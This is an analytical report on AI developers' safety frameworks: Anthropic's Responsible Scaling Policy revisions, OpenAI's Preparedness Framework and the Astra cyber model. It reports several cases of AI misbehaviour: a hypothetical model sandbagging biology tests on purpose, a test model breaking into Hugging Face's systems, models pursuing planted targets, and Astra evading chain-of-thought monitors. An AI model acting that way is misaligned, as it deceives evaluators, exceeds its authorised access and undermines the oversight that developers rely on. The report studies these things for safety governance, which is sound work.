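Equal weights beat the average judge in all five comparisons. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four comparisons for which Dawes gives a figure, because fitted weights are unreliable in small samples. Dawes's rule of thumb is to prefer fitted weights only when there are 15 or 20 past cases per indicator. Some of the evidence is weak, such as the admissions committee's 0.19, which comes from only 23 students.

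Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study the article describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did. A developer could similarly have biologists choose and score the indicators, then use a formula to combine the scores.

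*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), a later and much larger review, found a smaller advantage for formulas. Across 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The advantage did not depend on how much experience the experts had. A good panel of experts could well match a formula, but these results give little reason to expect it to do better just because its members are eminent.

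### Broken legs and missing outcomes

Meehl also raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should overrule the formula, because it doesn't account for such a rare event.

Suppose a model scores below the cut-off on five biology tests, but the transcripts show that it recognised the tests and gave wrong answers on purpose. A formula that uses only the scores would count five reassuring results. An expert who reads the transcripts should disregard the scores. Drafters can add a rule for this case, but they can't list every such fact in advance, especially when each generation of models behaves in new ways.

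People tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Dawes reports that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever been shown to do better than the formula. In another study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios of their own choosing to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better than that. Overriding a formula is most defensible when the expert can name the decisive fact and explain why the formula could not have included it.

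A second objection, which is stronger for AI than for medicine or banking, is that fitting a formula's weights requires known outcomes. Researchers in those fields could fit and check their formulas because they eventually learned who was ill and which firms failed. The AI-enabled catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, or at least not often enough to fit any weights. By Dawes's rule of thumb, even a five-indicator panel would need 75 to 100 models with known outcomes. The 60% and 20% in the worked example are invented, and a developer would have to guess the real figures.

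Dawes's answer for cases without outcome data is to use equal weights. The drafters then need to know only whether a higher value on each indicator means more or less risk. The Denver police did something like this in the 1970s, when the city was arguing over a new type of bullet. Policymakers said they cared about stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each criterion, and analysts weighted the three equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The analysts found a bullet that was better on these measures than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

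A developer could also fit a formula to its own experts' past verdicts. In the study of graduate students' grades, a formula fitted to each Illinois judge's predictions was more accurate than the judge, probably because a formula scores similar cases consistently. However, formulas with random weights did about as well, so the gain comes more from consistency than from any skill in how the judges weighted the evidence.

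Neither method determines where a developer should put the cut-off. Dawes defends these formulas mainly for choosing the best of several options, such as applicants for admission, which requires only a ranking. A safety framework has to decide whether one particular model is too dangerous for its present safeguards. A developer might reliably learn from an equally weighted total that this year's model is more dangerous than last year's, but still not know whether either has crossed the threshold. The research therefore gives stronger support for using formulas to combine indicators than for using them to decide what happens next.

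Equal weighting can also overcount correlated tests. If a panel has ten quizzes and one laboratory trial, equal weights give the quizzes ten-elevenths of the total. Averaging the quizzes first and giving that average the same weight as the trial would avoid this.

### Key risk indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) is the most developed proposal for bringing such panels into AI safety frameworks, and it borrows from risk management in other industries. The developer first sets a risk threshold, called a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. The developer then chooses key risk indicators, which measure danger, and key control indicators, which measure how well safeguards work. A risk indicator might be a score on a hacking benchmark, and a control indicator might be how often users get around the safeguards.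 Some risk indicators come from outside the model, such as a rise in the criminal use of AI.

The framework links the two kinds of indicator through if-then commitments. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, a control indicator must reach a corresponding threshold, or development stops. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. If a model scores 60%, the developer must meet a stated level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the strength of the controls determine the third.

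Despite its many indicators, this is closer to a set of bright-line triggers than to a signal panel, because a single risk indicator can set off the response. The risk tolerance connects the triggers, and the developer divides it among different dangers like a budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has since used the same concepts to assess what developers publish.

This approach depends on the link between a benchmark score and a probability of harm, which Campos and colleagues concede is still difficult to establish. They suggest asking experts through a Delphi survey, in which participants give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. For example, the experts might name a hacking task that, if a model could complete it, would indicate that the model raises a criminal group's chance of planting malicious software in a large American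 company by ten percentage points.

### Asking experts for numbers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which cybersecurity and AI specialists used performance on the Cybench benchmark to estimate probabilities in a model of a cyberattack. The paper calls the result preliminary. It suggests trying more participants, longer discussion and more rounds, and extending the method to other steps of an attack and other risks.

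*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends this idea by breaking a harmful scenario into parameters, such as the chance that a given step succeeds, and assigning each one a benchmark. Experts estimate the parameter's value at five levels of ability, each represented by a benchmark task. They first work alone, giving a best guess and a range for each estimate. Then they discuss their answers and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second set. This procedure, the IDEA protocol, is meant to reduce overconfidence. It is also laborious, because a scenario with 30 parameters would need 150 estimates from each expert in each round.

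This arrangement uses expert judgment before the verdict. If the experts set the probabilities before anyone tests the new model, a fixed calculation can turn the model's scores into a risk estimate, and the experts cannot adjust the weights to suit the result. Outsiders can also see which assumption matters most and challenge it. This is close to the division of labour that Dawes recommends. The one large difference is that Dawes's experts only had to say which indicators mattered and in which direction, whereas these experts must supply probabilities for events they have rarely or never observed.

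Discussion may not correct the experts' errors either. Specialists who have read the same papers are likely to make similar mistakes, and their agreement can make a poorly founded estimate look reliable. Researchers can test some of the smaller estimates directly, though. They can measure in an experiment how much a model improves the success rate of phishing emails, even if nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Such tests would show which experts estimate the measurable steps well, and therefore whose estimates deserve more weight on the rest.

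## Why did Anthropic move from fixed triggers to written risk judgments?

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The first version relied heavily on tests and numbers chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company began using expert judgment to decide whether a model had reached a capability threshold, but it kept a fixed response for models that had reached one. In February 2026 it gave up most of that fixed response too.

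### Preset tests and a sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 tied levels of model capability to sets of safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company specified its tests in advance and ran them every three months. The policy also fixed the share of computing power to spend on elicitation at 1% and set a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. A test had to give warning while a model was still that far short of the dangerous level.

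On its public page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. Evaluators finished one round of tests three days late. They replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy without first changing the policy, which was ambiguous about whether they had to. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no method for predicting it confidently.

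Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The missing buffer still exposes a weakness in the original design, because the policy set an exact number and the company could not tell whether it had met that number. The late tests point to a different problem. The evaluators used the three extra days to improve elicitation, so meeting the deadline would have made the tests worse. The next version of the policy doubled the testing interval to six months.

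### The rule-out case

Version 2.0, of October 2024, reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to make a rule-out case, a written argument that a model was still far enough below each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because preset tests could miss new dangers or be much stricter than the threshold they stood for, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

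Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes how staff had to make the case that a model had not crossed a threshold. They first mapped the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause harm. They then needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and had to check that a low score did not come from a badly designed test. They had to test versions without refusal training and allow for the tools and further training a realistic attacker could use. Finally, they informally forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If it was not, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

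People judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the policy still fixed what Anthropic had to do next. A model over the threshold for biological weapons needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the weights by criminals and other non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not put these in place or find an equivalent stopgap, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security measures were ready.

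The same revision weakened one trigger. Version 1.0 automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic now believed that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which works like an alert threshold. By version 2.2, a model reached the checkpoint if it could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic then had to start testing for the full threshold on automated AI research and aim to have the ASL-3 security measures nearly ready.

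SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' frameworks, criticised the 2024 revision for abandoning quantitative thresholds. A sixfold buffer would be easier for outsiders to check than a claim that a model is "sufficiently" far from a threshold. The loss was smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had not been able to measure the buffer. But dropping the number also removed a standard that the company had found it did not meet.

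### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping a novice make a biological weapon was low. Under the policy, that was sufficient reason to activate them, even though Anthropic had not established that the model could provide such help. Anthropic had anticipated this situation in a footnote to version 2.2 of the policy, where it wrote that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

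Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the safeguards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this threshold was large numbers of users getting answers without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, more likely to cause this than theft of the weights.

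The activation shows that a rule-out case can lead a developer to act while the evidence is still ambiguous, which a trigger based on proof of danger cannot do. Anthropic could bear the burden of acting because the new safeguards let it keep selling the model. The next set of thresholds carried a much heavier burden.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the subjective verdict

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to maintain ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case", which identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. It required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect the model's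 weights from state-backed attackers.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the models were passing the tests and the remaining assessments were "based on vibes".

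Anthropic had already prepared for this difficulty. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, examining whether the model might undermine its users' work or safety measures. The company therefore published much of what an affirmative case would have covered for Opus 4.6, even though it had judged the model to be below the line. Its classification of the model mattered less because it would write the analysis either way.

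### Version 3.0 and the end of the fixed response

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic cites a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several companies, and if only the careful ones paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

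*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes what the company dropped. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. It now treats protecting model weights from theft by states as a recommendation for the industry. It also removed the lower AI research threshold and the commitment to an affirmative case. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, but stopped listing the controls that future models would need because it had found such lists "overly rigid".

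The pause had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 replaced the fixed response with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated targets for security and other safeguards, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. A risk report, due every three to six months, covers the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. For each danger, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether a threshold has been crossed, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

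These reports are long chains of argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misaligned models (models with harmful goals or tendencies that their developer did not intend) rests on eight claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The chapter also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company thinks. Readers can see where the argument is weakest, but it has no threshold score at which the conclusion would change.

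### Karnofsky's grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He believes that he and others were wrong in 2023 to imagine a single line at which a model would become dangerous and everyone could see that it had. In practice there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. He gives the example of biological weapons, where Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after activating ASL-3, even after a large randomised trial.

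The grey zone matters because the old policy would next have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against state attackers. The company's leaders thought models might reach the higher thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He also doubted that a pause in the grey zone would alarm anyone, because he thought governments would see a company that could not prove its case and competitors would see an opportunity.

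Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines would therefore have hurt Anthropic badly and, in Karnofsky's view, done the public little good. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He considered this pressure harmful to honest assessment, though he doesn't think it led the company to make an unreasonable decision.

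Karnofsky also believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the old policy, because the work needed many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the ASL-3 target for jailbreaks was. The targets beyond it were out of reach.

Karnofsky led the change, so he had an interest in defending it. But a company gains little from admitting that its rules put pressure on its safety assessments, which makes that part of the account more credible. The admission supports a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. If a severe consequence distorts an assessment, the company can soften the consequence, as Anthropic did, or give the assessment to someone the consequence would not affect. Softening the consequence also leaves some pressure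 in place, because a report that called the company's own products dangerous would still be bad for business.

### What the critics objected to

Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to view it fairly positively. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise to pause and honour it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the third. They also welcomed risk reports on internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

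They still worried that without the promise, Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, and that if it admitted to high risk in a report, this would cause less alarm than a pause. They also worried that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. And they argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for it.

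Mowshowitz was much more critical. Version 3.0 calls for developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always persuade itself if enough depends on the answer. He accepts that a risk report is more likely to be honest when it cannot block a release. But no other part of the policy is required to block a release either, and he fears Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. He also wanted a threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and a doubling of AI progress, since the new policy left a large gap there.

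These critics differ mainly over how much the old promise mattered. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they think it gave up little by dropping the promise. Mowshowitz thinks that even an imperfect promise put useful pressure on the company, because breaking it would have been visible. Nobody can settle this from the record, because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to keep the promise.

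### The thresholds of version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version in early November. It has four thresholds.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
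| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring | A strong argument that it will not commit such sabotage |
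| Automated research | It fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the model's own goals |

The first three thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "plausible", so they work as standards even though Anthropic wrote them in advance. The policy is more exact about a few details of the novel weapons threshold. It gives hundreds as an example of how many rare specialists there are, and it compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

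Anthropic has also lowered this threshold in one respect. Version 3.0, as Mowshowitz quotes it, required the weapon to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while version 3.4 requires only comparable damage.

### The automated-research threshold, clause by clause

The fourth threshold contains the policy's most prominent number. For now, Anthropic applies the threshold only to AI research, which is easier to assess than other fields and could make every other danger arrive sooner. One of the two ways to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

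The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires the pace to double, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer must achieve an 81-fold increase in one year to double the pace. An 18-fold increase is twice the normal 9-fold increase but only about 1.3 times the normal pace. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

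Anthropic must compare the pace of progress with two baselines. One is the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The other is the pace it would expect now without such help. The first comes from the company's records, but the second is always an estimate, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have advanced without Claude.

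Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough. The automation of research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra compute or generally higher productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Two people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because they could differ on what caused the acceleration or what would happen next.

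Anthropic has had trouble settling on this wording. In March 2025, version 2.1 split an earlier threshold into two levels, which carried over into version 2.2. Version 3.0 kept only the higher level and defined it as compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers were unsure whether this referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress.

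Version 3.4 dealt with a harder case, in which other sources of progress weaken enough to halve the pace, but AI tools double it back to the old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because there would be a strong argument that the trend would stay steady. The threshold is meant to identify the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones that speed up the work further. The company concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

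The policy still sets two firm requirements at this threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it must match their overall level of safety or delay. Both requirements depend on Anthropic knowing a great deal about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it often will not.

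### The verdicts of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was close to the threshold of a twofold AI speedup in its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

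METR read the private version and, from one of its leading indicators, calculated an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's own example, that would correspond to a 76-fold increase in effective compute in a year, short of the 81-fold increase the threshold requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

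METR also made its own estimate, with data up to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A cut-off at 2 cannot give a clear answer when the measurement is that uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the same findings and the wording of version 3.4 that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Other outsiders could do little to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

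Anthropic then published two different judgments on consecutive days, which Zinner (2026) compares in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its tests, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. On 10 November, however, the company announced in a revised prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

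The verdicts are compatible because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. Relying on forecasts also makes sense because, as Zinner explains, by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark results, the research behind it has already happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

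Nine months after Anthropic removed the threat of a compulsory pause, it declared a threshold crossed before the evidence required it, roughly as Karnofsky's account would predict. However, one case is weak support, and the share sale could also explain the early declaration, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks early, whatever its safety policy requires.

The determination did not trigger a fixed response. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Apart from the two rules about competitors, version 3.4 leaves such a pause to the company's discretion, so it could not have been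 predicted from the policy and the determination alone.

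## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers mix thresholds and judgment?

OpenAI's policy still contains the kind of rule that Anthropic gave up in February 2026. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 the company found that one of its models had reached that level, so the rule has been tested in practice, unlike Anthropic's promise to pause.

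### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger.

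| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits operationally useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
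| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Most of these thresholds work as standards, because someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help or a well-defended target. The main exception is the second route to Critical self-improvement. OpenAI's example is making as much progress in about four weeks as it made between its o1 and o3 models. OpenAI compares this pace with its pace in a past year, which is easier to check than Anthropic's estimate of how fast it would now be moving without AI. But OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI also calls this measure a lagging indicator, because the faster pace has to last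 for several months.

At the High capability threshold, OpenAI must apply a stated set of security controls. In biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse in place before release. It needs safeguards against unauthorised actions by a High cybersecurity model before using that model widely inside the company. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework does not list the safeguards for that level, and it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified them.

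People make two decisions within this structure, and the first is whether a model has reached a level. OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand that suggests the model may have reached the level. These scores work as alert thresholds. OpenAI may then order slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. An internal advisory group decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and management accepts or rejects its recommendations. The group never has to reach a verdict because of a score, since it can always ask for more evidence first.

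The second decision is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework gives many examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns against treating them as a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, credits the framework with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. It mainly objects that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that the safeguards work, and so has not committed itself to much. The objection seems fair, because if a developer judges for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, a rule requiring sufficient safeguards mostly obliges it to write down its reasons.

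OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that one company's safeguards prevent less harm once the same capability is available elsewhere without them. OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's exception of October 2024, which covered rivals that were only about to pass a threshold.

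OpenAI could also reach the same result less visibly. When its advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A competitor's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate without any formal adjustment, so the duty to announce an adjustment would not apply.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European law. The document described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach. Less than three months later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

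### Astra, from suspicion to release

Before Astra, OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. Then, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking ability, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The breach did not involve Astra but influenced how OpenAI handled it.

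On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever Astra worked as an agent, including during training.

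OpenAI's framework lets the company start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. In practice, OpenAI acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, the same cautious standard Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

On 18 August OpenAI announced the rewrite. By Constantin's account, the company thought the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that underscored the growing risks. OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and had put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new form of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its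 most capable models. The monitoring was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and used about 20% more computing power.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements but still held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that rating in any category. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

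Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful cyber requests. In a set of jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the previous models. OpenAI applied a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considered risky, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also gave customers a version of its internal monitoring, which can stop a task when the model seems to be acting without authorisation, and warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

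OpenAI had also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Astra has more control over that text, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was therefore relying more on monitoring just as the model became better at avoiding it. However, monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning did better in several of the tests.

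### Which evidence was a score and which was a judgment

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence for the Critical rating. The evidence includes scores, some of them from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without their source code, with four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: defeating software of the kind that contains models inside OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
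| FrontierCyber (Irregular): finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): long attack exercises, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. That score may overstate Astra's ability, because the benchmark uses known software flaws that the model may have learned about in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol.

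OpenAI gave no cut-off for any of these tests, so readers cannot tell what score would have warranted a Critical rating. It had also retired the two benchmarks it had used to assess the High level, because they were saturated. The scores show convincingly that Astra was far more capable than Sol, but they do not show on their own that it had crossed a threshold.

The expert-led tests matched the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well defended. They supervised the model for safety but could not offer it ideas or steer its research. Astra succeeded against both targets. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours, but the specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had Astra try again on the public version,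 which took another 12 hours. Under a fixed scoring rule, the first attempt might have counted as a success and ended the test.

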